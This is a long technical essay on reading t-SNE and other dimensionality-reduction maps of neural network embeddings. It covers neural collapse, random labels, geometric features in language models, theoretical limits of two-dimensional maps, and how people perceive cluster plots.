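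The exact shape can change with a single training setting, even when the data stay the same. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, analysed the same simplified model with a squared-error loss. As they increased the penalty on the constant term of the final classifier, the class means, measured from the origin, changed from the arrangement above to one in which they were perpendicular to each other.

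Real networks don't always collapse completely. Hoyt and Owen (2021) give an example in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, where many classes formed long ellipsoids stretching towards the origin instead of round clusters.

Where collapse does occur, it produces tight clusters that are far apart, which t-SNE handles best. The silhouette score by class approaches 1. A t-SNE map of the training inputs will show clean, single-coloured islands, which depict the embeddings correctly but result from the network's training. The distances between the islands mean very little, since the class means are all equally far apart in the embedding space.

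### Collapse with random labels

Zhu and colleagues' simplified model includes the labels but not the inputs, which implies that a network should collapse for any labels it can fit. They tested this by randomly labeling every CIFAR-10 training image and training networks of different widths. Wider networks made fewer training errors and collapsed more strongly, and sufficiently wide ones fitted every random label. In those networks, the embeddings formed ten tight, well-separated clusters, one for each label, although each cluster contained a random mixture of cats, trucks and the other real classes.

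A less extreme experiment gives a similar result. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and trained networks on the resulting 20 labels. The embeddings of the training images first formed ten clusters that matched the real classes. Later they separated into 20, with the two halves of each class still closer to each other than to the rest. A map of these embeddings could show two clusters of cats that differ only in their randomly assigned labels, and a reader would probably look for a real difference between them.

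Memorizing random labels doesn't teach a network to classify new images. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, each from different initial weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, their accuracy stayed near chance, and they disagreed more and more with one another while each became more confident. The contrast between training and unseen images was even stronger when Attri and Guth replaced the photographs with random pixels.

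Such a network makes confident predictions on unseen images, so a map of held-out images coloured by those predictions could still show orderly regions, even though the true labels would be mixed throughout.

The geometry also depends on which layer is plotted. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained on random labels with data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) still learned useful features, and only the last layers fitted the random labels. A map of an earlier layer might therefore show the real classes while a map of the last layer showed the random ones, so neither map alone would be enough to see what the network had learned.

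### Maps of training inputs and held-out inputs

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) measures collapse separately on training and test images. The measure is the average squared distance of embeddings from their class mean, divided by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. For ten equidistant classes in many dimensions, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a silhouette score of about 0.91, and a ratio of 1 to about 0.31.

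On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the ratio fell towards zero on the training images but not on the test images. The same gap appeared across five image data sets and several architectures, although in some cases, such as a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the training ratio also stayed above zero. Hui and colleagues argue that new inputs cannot all collapse fully onto their correct class means, because this would have to hold for training sets of any size. Even a network trained on ten examples would have to place every new image at the mean of its correct class.

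They also varied the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000, stopping training at the same very low loss each time. With more images, the test embeddings became more compact and the training embeddings less so. A researcher who compared the training maps would have preferred the worse network, which was trained on less data.

The difference between training and test images is visible in t-SNE maps. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues mapped the last hidden layer of two networks trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. For a convolutional network, neighbour purity in the map, computed from each point's six nearest neighbours, was 93.83% on training images and 85.02% on test images. For a simpler network, it was 71.43% and 67%. The simpler network's gap is probably smaller because it had fitted the training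 images less closely, classifying only about 82% of them correctly.

Rauber and colleagues also mapped a network before any training. On test images of MNIST digits, the untrained network's map had a purity of 83.78%, compared with 89.12% for the raw pixels and 98.36% after training. Most of the separation in the trained network's map was therefore already in the data, and the random initial weights preserved most of it. On SVHN, where the digits vary much more in colour and background, the untrained version of the simpler network reached only 20.94%. Training raised this to 67%, which is far better evidence of learning than a cleaner-looking MNIST map would be.

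Clean maps of training data also can't be used to rank networks by test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with three different optimisation algorithms. All three produced collapse, but the networks' test accuracy differed notably. Hui and colleagues conclude that collapse mainly reflects how training minimises the loss, and that its connection to performance on new inputs is unclear.

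Papyan and colleagues did find that test accuracy tended to improve as collapse progressed. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) identifies theoretical conditions under which within-class collapse and vanishing test error occur together. But networks can also collapse when trained on random labels, so collapse does not in general imply low test error. A t-SNE map of the training data can confirm that the network fitted its labels, but training accuracy already measures that more precisely.

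### Distinctions that the labels leave out

Training labels do not fully determine the embeddings. Yang and colleagues also merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its embeddings collapsed. A PCA map showed five clusters, but separate t-SNE maps of each pair showed the two original classes as distinct clusters, even after the network had made 1,000 passes through the training data.

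Yang and colleagues tested whether the islands reflected real separation in the embeddings. They split each t-SNE map in two with a clustering algorithm and trained a linear probe on the embeddings, using the ten resulting groups as labels. On test images, the probe identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, nearly matching a network trained on all ten labels. The method used no information about the original classes except their number and, afterwards, the matching of groups to class names. t-SNE could reveal the remaining variation because it discards absolute scale.

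A held-out test confirmed the finer structure that the map suggested, but not every network has it. Yang and colleagues found it in two families of architecture but not in a third, VGG. It was also weaker when the merged classes were similar. In a network trained on the 20 official categories of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, while buses and trains stayed apart from them.

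Hoyt and Owen saw a distinction between two kinds of bag fade as images passed through a network. They mapped held-out images at successive layers of a ResNet50 that classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Up to layer 49, the class "bag" formed two widely separated clusters, one of purses with a raised handle and the other of clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged near the end, at layers 163 to 173. Distinguishing the two kinds of bag does not lower the training loss, so the distinction can fade without reducing accuracy.

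This affects anyone who wants to reuse the embeddings for another task. Hui and colleagues pre-trained networks on two broad classes, odd and even digits for MNIST and animals and objects for CIFAR-10, and then fine-tuned them to recognise the individual classes. Networks that had collapsed more during pre-training were less accurate on the second task. If embeddings of new images collapsed completely onto two points, no classifier using them could exceed 20% accuracy on ten equally common classes. A pre-trained network with a tidier t-SNE map may therefore be less useful for a new task.

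In Rauber and colleagues' maps of SVHN, by contrast, each digit class split into two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and the other of light digits on dark backgrounds. They reasoned that this difference was irrelevant to the task, so they converted every image to show only its edges and trained the networks again. Test accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the simpler network and 0.65 for the convolutional one, and the double clusters disappeared. Edge images remove other variation too, so the gain doesn't prove that the split had lowered accuracy. But the disappearance of the double clusters is strong evidence that they reflected brightness and were not an accident of the projection.

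### Contrastive training

Networks can also learn embeddings without class labels, often with a contrastive loss. A researcher makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and scales all embeddings to length 1, which places them on a sphere. For a copy with embedding $z$ whose partner has embedding $z'$, a common form of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z'/\tau}}{\sum_{v} e^{z \cdot v/\tau}}.$$

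The sum runs over the partner and the copies of other images in the same batch, and the temperature $\tau$ is a constant. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the partner in place of the correct class. Raising the numerator pulls the two copies together, and lowering the denominator pushes the other images away. With $\tau = 0.1$, another image with a cosine similarity of 0.5 adds $e^5 \approx 148$ to the sum, while one with a similarity of 0 adds 1. The loss therefore mainly pushes away the other images that are most similar.

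Zhu and colleagues point out the parallel with neural collapse. Each image and its copies act as a class, so the classes soon outnumber the dimensions and cannot all be equally far apart. Copies of the same image still end up close together (alignment), and different images spread over the sphere as evenly as possible (uniformity).

Because of alignment, a map that includes several copies of each image will show small, tight groups produced by the training. Uniformity makes the large-scale layout hard to interpret. When points are spread evenly over a unit sphere in 128 dimensions, two points are typically about 1.41 apart, and even the nearest of 10,000 others is about 1.16 away. t-SNE exaggerates these small differences, and Li and Mossel's results on spheres suggest that points far apart on the sphere will often be neighbours in the map.

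Class islands in such a map are more informative than those in a map of a supervised network's training images. The network is trained without class labels, so fitting random labels cannot produce the islands. The loss also pushes two different cats apart just as it pushes a cat from a truck. If cats still gather in one region, the network must have given them similar embeddings for another reason, such as shared shapes or textures.

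However, the choice of alterations affects the embeddings. If the copies differ in colour, training pulls differently coloured versions of an image together, so the embeddings tend to ignore colour. Two classes that differ mainly in colour, such as two species of bird, may then overlap in the map. This overlap would reflect the researcher's choice of alterations and would not show that the network cannot distinguish the birds. Classes can also be separable when the map shows no gap between them.

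### Circles for days and months

Neural collapse is a less useful guide to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for a fully collapsed arrangement. The number of classes can be at most one more than the number of dimensions, but a language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its embedding dimension. Inputs with nearly the same embedding must also have the same label, but the same words can have several correct next tokens.

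Researchers have found curved arrangements of embeddings in these models and tested whether the models use them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the embeddings from one group at a time, and applied PCA to the result. In GPT-2, one group produced a circle of the days of the week in calendar order, and others produced circles of months and of the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B, a later and larger model, also had the circles of days and months.

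Calendar order is unlikely to be an accident, since seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders. But Engels and colleagues searched among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 and chose the PCA axes that showed the circles most clearly. A circle can also have a trivial cause. If the text around each day most resembles the text around the days before and after it, PCA will draw a ring, just as it draws an arc for a sequence with two ends. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites two other 2026 studies that trace such geometry to regularities in the training data.

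Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether the models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and counting the correct answers.

| Model | Days of the week (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. A PCA map of its embeddings would look like evidence of an ability it lacks.

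In the two models that could do the task, the researchers changed the embedding of the day or month in the question. They reduced this embedding to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle with the days or months at equal angles. Then they moved the point on the circle to a different day or month and replaced the rest of the embedding with its average over all the questions, so that only the circle could identify it. They did this 294 times for days and 1,584 times for months.

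In the early layers, changing the circle shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole embedding with one from a question about the other day. In another test, the point was placed at many angles and distances from the centre in Mistral 7B, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

They also tested the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which they had not chosen to suit the task. They scored each intervention by the model's preference for the original answer over the new one, so a more negative score means a more successful intervention. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, this plane scored −2.01 and a circle fitted directly to the task scored −2.58. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the plane scored −2.32 and the circle scored 0.029, which means the circle had almost no effect. A pattern that still works in a layer where it wasn't fitted is much less likely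 to be a product of the fitting.

These tests establish that the models can read the day from the circle, but not how they then do the arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the computation, and that Llama answers such questions with base-10 addition. This is compatible with the test results if the model reads the day from its position on the circle and converts it to an ordinary number before adding.

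### Helices for numbers and curves for character counts

Language models also seem to use a curve for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that the models represent numbers on a generalised helix. A helix combines a straight line, which can track a number's size, with circles, which can track quantities that repeat, such as the last digit. Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On a clock face with ten hours, for example, moving 7 steps and then 5 more ends at 2, the last digit of 12. A network can compute the new position from the two old ones using the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Earlier work had found this "Clock" method in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic.

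Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the steps by which one model adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The model first represents each number as a helix. Layers 14 to 18 combine these into a helix for $a+b$. Layers 19 to 27 then turn that helix into an answer, with the help of a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. To find out which components mattered, the researchers used activation patching: they replaced part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from a different question and measured the change in the answer.

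At some layers, a nine-parameter helix formula for $a+b$ matched the embeddings better than a 27-dimensional PCA, even though PCA can pick whichever directions fit the data best and the helix has to follow a fixed formula. This is better evidence of a helix than a spiral in a plot would be.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than individual letters, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. They found that the model represents this count on curved, low-dimensional surfaces, with families of sparse features that are each active over part of the range. Attention heads then twist these surfaces to estimate how much room remains on the line. Finally, the model arranges the estimates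 so that a flat boundary separates cases where it should break the line from cases where it should not.

They confirmed the mechanism by intervening on the model. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions. These failures are persuasive evidence for the mechanism, because an explanation that fit only the plotted data would not normally lead anyone to new inputs that make the model fail.

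### A ring or seven spokes

An intervention can support part of a geometric claim without testing the rest. The circle of weekdays suggests a continuous ring, on which a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where the embedding for "very late on Monday" was shifted towards Tuesday and the one for "very early on Monday" towards Sunday.

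Gupta and colleagues tested the idea mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average embeddings of the seven days and moved the embedding along it at a constant speed in an early layer. The model's later layers and its predictions changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They also measured how strongly small changes to the embedding affected a late layer, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day. Each region extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spoke of a wheel.

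Next they looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between weekdays on the ring. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. The times shifted the embeddings along the ring, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3°. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size as the clock times did.

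To test whether the small shifts mattered, Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday embedding halfway to the next day along the ring in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the ring that separates early from late times changed the prediction by −1.8 hours when made towards "early" and +1.1 hours when made towards "late", so the model did represent the time of day, but not on the ring.

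As sentences went from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days, the embeddings moved inwards along one day's spoke and stayed at about the same angle, so uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius.

Ordinary text at first seemed to contradict this. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, used a third of them to find the plane of the ring, and examined the rest. Embeddings of the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so a map of these points would look like a continuous band. They then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions to remove the contribution of the rest of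 the excerpt. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The context had mostly moved all seven days together instead of moving any of them around the ring.

The interventions by Engels and colleagues still show that a day's position on the circle affects the answer, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the circle is spurious. Their sensitivity measurements are less conclusive than their other tests, because the model's scores for the weekday names account for part of the pattern and researchers do not yet fully understand why some regions of the embedding space are insensitive to small changes. Weekdays also have only seven possible values, so they may be unusually likely to form separate clusters. The same tests on a continuous quantity, such as colour, could give a different result.

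## Can classes be separable when the plot shows no separation?

Classes can be separable even when the plot shows a single mixed cloud. The weekday embeddings in ordinary text would have looked like a continuous band, and seven clusters appeared only after Gupta and colleagues subtracted what the rest of each excerpt contributed. A classifier can learn to ignore that kind of variation. t-SNE uses only the distances between embeddings and plots them in only two dimensions, and either limit can hide classes.

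### Neighbours that do not fit in a plane

In 100 dimensions, 100 points can each lie at distance 1 from a centre, along perpendicular axes, with any two of them 1.41 apart. All 100 are neighbours of the centre but not of one another. In a plane, at most five points can be closer to a centre than to each other. With six, two must be at most 60° apart as seen from the centre, so they are at least as close to each other as the farther one is to the centre. A two-dimensional map of all 101 points must therefore separate some true neighbours or create some false ones.

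Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that this problem is the rule for large data sets. They describe the data by a neighbour graph, which links each pair of points that count as neighbours. A map preserves the graph if there is some radius $r$ such that neighbours are less than $r$ apart and all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart. With $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover every link by measuring distances in the map. A smaller $\alpha$ lets the two kinds of pair overlap. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 and any $n$ above 82, all but a share $2^{-n/5}$ of the possible graphs on $n$ points need at least

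$$\frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}$$

dimensions. This grows without limit as $n$ increases, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough, whatever method draws the map.

The proof is a counting argument. In nearly every large graph, any two points share a neighbour, so no two points on the map can be more than $2r$ apart. Points closer than $\alpha r$ must be neighbours, so a patch of the map narrower than $\alpha r$ can hold only mutual neighbours. Groups of mutual neighbours are small in a typical graph, so the map needs many patches, but a low-dimensional space can fit only a limited number of them in a region $2r$ across.

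The theorem's explicit bound is weak for maps of ordinary size. It uses a definition of dimension that applies to any kind of distance and gives the plane a value of 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound exceeds 3 only above about a million points. The bound is much stronger if the map uses ordinary Euclidean distance and the reader must be able to recover every link. Nearly all graphs on $n$ points then need at least $n/15 - 1/4$ dimensions, which rules out the plane from about 50 points and requires more than 660 dimensions for 10,000 points.

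"Nearly all" refers to graphs, not to the data sets researchers have. A graph chosen at random links about half of all pairs, while t-SNE typically gives each point a few dozen effective neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also studied graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. The required dimension still grows with $n$, but more slowly, and the linear barrier for Euclidean distance disappears. The neighbour graphs of real embeddings are also far from random, since neighbours of the same point are often neighbours of each other. Graphs that form paths, cycles or groups of mutual neighbours fit into very few dimensions.

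The theorem also concerns neighbourhoods, not classes. Snoeck and colleagues point out that it does not contradict the proof by Arora and colleagues that t-SNE can display well-separated clusters. A map can scramble the neighbours within each cluster and still keep the clusters apart. Some information must be lost in two dimensions, but whether that includes the distinction between classes depends on the method and the data.

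### Clusters that t-SNE failed to show

In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real data sets in which t-SNE failed to show the clusters. They called a data set well clusterable if large affinities were much more common within clusters than between them, and they checked this before drawing any map. When they sorted the table of affinities by cluster, the large values formed blocks along the diagonal, so t-SNE's input contained the information needed to show the clusters.

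One study ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the default, on five data sets ranging from 58,000 records with nine measurements each to 11 million simulated particle collisions. In three of the maps, the points formed one large diamond of many small groups, with no major clusters. A map of a million cells was nearly a uniform ball, and the researchers called the map of the particle data a hairball.

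Tuning t-SNE did not reveal the clusters in the three smallest data sets. Yang and colleagues varied the perplexity from 10 to 150, tried map curves that fall off faster than the standard Student curve, and tried two other optimisation algorithms. One of these algorithms reached the lowest loss on all three data sets, but its maps still consisted of small pieces. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, even though its maps had a higher, and therefore worse, t-SNE loss than the maps that hid the clusters in all three cases.

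These inputs were measurements, not a network's embeddings, and a better starting layout might have brought some of the small groups together. But a poor start cannot explain why the clearer maps had a higher loss. The result also fits Li and Mossel's finding that successful maps may depend on where gradient descent stops.

The clustering guarantees do not cover these cases because the data violate their assumptions. Yang and colleagues counted the pairs that fall below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum affinity within a cluster, and the pairs that fall below Arora and colleagues' minimum distance between clusters. For the distance condition, the table shows the smallest share of failures at any value of $\gamma$, which sets how strict the condition is.

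| Data set | Same-cluster pairs with too little affinity, perplexity 30 | The same, perplexity 500 | Different-cluster pairs that are too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL20 (photographs of objects) | 9.7% | 0.01% | 52.6% |
| DIGITS (handwritten digits) | 30.4% | 0.1% | 82.9% |
| MNIST | 65.2% | 13.7% | 98.7% |
| SHUTTLE | 89.9% | 51.2% | 95.9% |
| IJCNN (engine data) | 82.6% | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| TOMORADAR (radar profiles of forests) | 90.6% | 55.9% | over 99.9% |

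At perplexity 30, most pairs of points in a large cluster have almost no affinity, so t-SNE does little to pull distant parts of the cluster together. Raising the perplexity links more pairs but also blurs the boundaries, and Yang and colleagues report that only one big clump remains when the perplexity is too high.

MNIST doesn't meet either condition, yet van der Maaten and Hinton's t-SNE map separated its digits almost perfectly. The conditions are sufficient for a good map but not necessary, because a chain of close neighbours can hold a cluster together even if the points at its two ends have no affinity with each other.

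### One point that hides two classes

Adding a single point can hide clusters in a t-SNE map. t-SNE had drawn Bergam and colleagues' 400 points, sampled from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, as two groups. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE map, but a PCA map still showed them, with the new point between them. The same thing happened with datasets of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

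In many dimensions, the points of a Gaussian cloud lie near the surface of a sphere, so a point added at the centre is much closer to all the others than they are to one another. If two classes in 2,000 dimensions have variance 1 along each coordinate and centres 10 apart, two points of the same class have a squared distance of about 4,000. The squared distance from any point to the overall mean is only about 2,025, of which 2,000 comes from the spread within the class and 25 from the offset of the class centre. A point added at the overall mean is therefore the nearest neighbour of every other point.

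At perplexity 30, each point must divide its affinity among about 30 effective neighbours. Because the added point is so much closer than the rest, t-SNE widens the bandwidth until the distant points together get a substantial share, and at that width it hardly distinguishes between them. With 200 points per class, the Gaussian formulas assign about 54% of each point's affinity to the added point, roughly 26% to its own class and 19% to the other. Without the added point, about 87% goes to its own class. Both classes are therefore attached mainly to the same central point, and t-SNE draws them around it.

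Lower perplexities make the effect stronger. At perplexity 1, all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour, and Bergam and colleagues used this to prove an extreme case with two data sets. The first has no clusters, because all its squared distances are 1. The second has squared distances of 1 within each half of the data and 3 between the halves, which gives a silhouette score of 0.42. Adding the mean of each data set as an extra point makes it the nearest neighbour of every original point. The two data sets then have identical affinities, so t-SNE maps at that perplexity cannot distinguish them.

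The experiments show similar damage at ordinary settings, not just at perplexity 1, which nobody uses for real maps. In one, Bergam and colleagues added 220 points to the 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. They made each point by averaging one of two cluster centres, found by a clustering algorithm, with ten randomly chosen articles, so the new points lay between topics. The silhouette score of the articles in the t-SNE map, computed by topic and without the added points, fell by half, whereas the 1,100 distant outliers had caused no such damage.

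The articles' embeddings did not change in this experiment, so a classifier trained on them would have been exactly as accurate as before. The experiment therefore shows clearly that a plot can hide class separation. The added points were designed to disrupt the plot, and the experiment does not show how often natural data contain such points, but researchers can create them by accident. For example, someone might add the two class means to the data before running t-SNE to mark them on the map. In the 2,000-dimensional example, each mean has a squared distance of about 2,000 to points in its own class and 2,100 to points in the other, so both means are closer to every point than any ordinary point is.

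UMAP reacted less strongly to a single added point, but several of them could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

### Class differences that distances barely register

In the added-point experiments, t-SNE's input distances reflected the classes until the new points obscured that structure. In other embeddings, the distances hardly reflect the classes even without added points. The classes can still be linearly separable, because a linear rule can give a large weight to any coordinate that helps separate them, whereas Euclidean distance depends mostly on the coordinates that vary most.

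Suppose the means of two classes differ by 10 along one coordinate, where each class has a standard deviation of 1, and ten unrelated coordinates each have a standard deviation of 30. The unrelated coordinates add about 18,000 to the average squared distance between points, with a standard deviation of about 8,000, while the class difference adds only 100 for points in different classes. In a sample of 400 points, about 51% of a point's 30 nearest neighbours belong to its own class, barely more than chance. The best linear rule still misclassifies only one point in 3.5 million. Reducing the embeddings with PCA before t-SNE can make matters worse, because PCA discards the class direction if more coordinates vary strongly than it keeps.

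*Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) tested a masked autoencoder, a network that learns without labels by reconstructing hidden parts of its inputs. The test used the network's embeddings of small image patches to label image regions from a few examples. A linear probe did reasonably well, but a nearest-neighbour classifier failed, scoring 0.058. Removing the ten features with the highest variance raised that score to 0.170 without lowering the probe's performance. Removing more features made both classifiers worse. t-SNE starts from the same distances as a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it would probably mix the classes too.

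In *Multimodal Optical Feature Extraction with a Free-Space Photonic Extreme Learning Machine*, Kumari, Khisti and colleagues (2026) sent laser light through a display that encoded each input and recorded the result with a camera as 4,096 brightness values. The optical part was fixed, and they trained only a linear rule on the camera values, as in a linear probe. The rule was 96.56% accurate on new images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 95.67% accurate, or 287 correct out of 300, on recordings of the ten spoken digits. The t-SNE map of the images showed clear groups for the digits, but the map of the recordings looked blended, even though the rule classified the recordings almost as accurately.

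Accuracy was almost the same for the images and the recordings, even though their maps look very different. Kumari and colleagues attribute the blended map to class information that is spread thinly over all 4,096 values. Each value shifts slightly with the spoken digit, and a linear rule can add up thousands of these small shifts, much as it does for the two classes in 2,000 dimensions. Consistent with this, the camera vectors of the recordings were less similar within classes than those of the images. Because the vectors do not come from a trained network, the example shows that separable classes can look blended in a map, but not how often this happens with a network's embeddings.

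In *iGAiVA*, Jin, Carrasco-Revilla and Chen (2024) compared a t-SNE map of 39,100 IT support messages in 15 classes with a classifier's recall, the share of each class that it labelled correctly. Messages about passwords and device security were scattered across the map, but their recall was 0.892. Messages about printer problems formed a clump, but their recall was only 0.769. Class size probably explains part of the difference, since the password class had more than three times as many messages as the printer class and recall tended to rise with size. In other cases the map matched recall better. A class of only 471 messages stood apart from the others and had a recall of 0.926, while a class that was mostly mingled with others reached only 0.626.

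### Probes on sentence embeddings

In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) tested whether t-SNE can reveal if a language model represents a property of sentences. They took 768-dimensional embeddings from several layers of BERT, a multilingual version of BERT and GPT-2. They then trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict the property from these embeddings, and measured its accuracy with ten-fold cross-validation.

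Each property had its own collection of sentences. The ambiguity data consisted of 461 image captions containing an ambiguous verb and 461 ordinary captions. The complexity data had two classes, simple and complex, based on ratings by 20 people, with 592 English and 551 Italian sentences in each class. The grammaticality data included about 5,000 sentences that people had judged acceptable or not, and 67 sets of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains an error.

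They also trained a classifier on simple word statistics (TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight) for comparison, since a probe that beats guessing may be picking up only vocabulary. One probe of BERT predicted ambiguity with 58% accuracy, above the 50% expected from guessing but below the 66% from word statistics. This result therefore offered little evidence that BERT represents ambiguity. For complexity, the probes beat the word statistics at nearly every layer.

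Some of the t-SNE maps showed no groups even though the probe's accuracy was high. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that researchers should train a probe before they look for clusters in a map, because classes can be separable without forming visible groups. Their evidence supports this, but the probe does not establish that the model represents complexity as such. The complex English sentences had an average length of 24.84, compared with 13.95 for the simple ones, and they acknowledge that the model may encode complexity as length alone, in which case the classes would still be separable.

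Other results show that maps and classifiers often agree. Benato, Falcão and Telea (2023), in *Linking data separation, visual separation, and classifier performance using pseudo-labeling*, trained networks with a contrastive loss on microscope images of intestinal parasites, only 1% of which had labels. They mapped the embeddings with t-SNE, spread the few labels to nearby points in the map, and trained a classifier on the resulting labels. Embeddings with better class separation gave better-separated maps, which gave better classifiers. In earlier work by the same group, spreading labels in the map led to better classifiers than spreading them among the original vectors.

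Benato and colleagues also describe Rauber and colleagues' finding that visual separation and classifier performance rose together when the map showed medium or high separation. A map with low separation gave no useful indication of how hard the classification would be. One would expect this asymmetry if t-SNE can lose class differences that a classifier can use.

### Can a clear map go with a poor classifier?

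Bhattacharya and colleagues also argue that the opposite mismatch, clear clusters with low classifier accuracy, is "impossible with proper optimization". They reason that classes that form clusters are linearly separable, so a well-trained classifier must succeed. The concentric rings show that clustered classes are not always linearly separable, but a probe with a hidden layer can draw curved boundaries, so this is a minor problem.

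The claim that the classes are separable is plausible for the plotted points when each group has a single colour and the labels had no influence on the embeddings. If labels were assigned by coin toss, the probability that 50 points would all have the same colour is $2^{-49}$, or about 1 in 560 trillion. A large single-coloured island therefore means that the affinities carry information about the label, and even copying the label of the nearest point will classify most of the plotted points correctly. This also holds for the impostor data of Bergam and colleagues.

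If the network saw the labels during training, class separation among its training embeddings doesn't show that new inputs will be separable. Networks that fit random CIFAR-10 labels cluster their training images by label, but no classifier can predict random labels for new images better than chance.

Choosing which points to plot can have a similar effect, as Bhattacharya and colleagues showed with the ambiguity data. The probe was only 58% accurate on these data, and the map showed no groups. They then selected half of the sentences. Starting from the two most distant sentences of opposite classes, they kept the sentences in each class that were closest to their own starting point or farthest from the other one. t-SNE then drew the two classes as separate clusters. A classifier would probably do well on the selected sentences, but the map is not reliable evidence about the other half or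 about new captions.

Clear clusters may also follow some attribute other than the class. One of the paper's own maps shows two distinct clusters that do not match the two classes, and the SVHN digits that split by brightness are another example. The claim therefore holds only if "clear clusters" means clusters that match the labels. Clusters in an uncoloured map, or in a map coloured by a different label, give no basis for expecting a classifier to succeed.

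A plot can disagree with the network's own classifications even on held-out inputs. *SincDPNet* (2026) describes a network that recognises bathroom activities from sound, and plots its embeddings of recordings from an environment not seen in training. The class "Basin Tap" formed a fairly compact region, but the network's recall for it was low. The recordings may have stayed together but fallen on the wrong side of a boundary that the network learned in training. If so, a new classifier trained on recordings from that environment might easily separate the class from the others, and the compact region would be a sign of separability that the network's own output did not reflect.

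## How well do people's readings of these plots match the data?

People interpret a map almost instantly, seeing dots that lie close together as one group and dots in separate areas as different things. De Bodt and colleagues attribute this to the Gestalt principles of perception. They consider this speed one of the main strengths of such maps, but they also blame it for much of the controversy, because a visual impression is hard to overcome even when it is wrong.

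### A test with sixty readers

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, tested how well people read maps made by twelve methods, including t-SNE, UMAP, PCA and MDS. The 60 participants were mostly graduate students, and 46 were from computer science. Each participant saw eight data sets mapped by every method. The data sets each had 151 to 1,083 points and three to eight classes. The points were all grey, so colour did not show which class they belonged to.

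In four tasks, participants drew a line around the groups they saw, the group containing a marked point, the group nearest to a marked group, and the densest group. The researchers marked the point with the lowest silhouette value in the original data, which made it a hard case. Precision was the share of selected points that belonged to the right class, and recall was the share of that class that the participant selected.

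| Task | Highest precision | Average precision, all methods | Average recall, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the groups | 89% (UMAP) | 69% | 67% |
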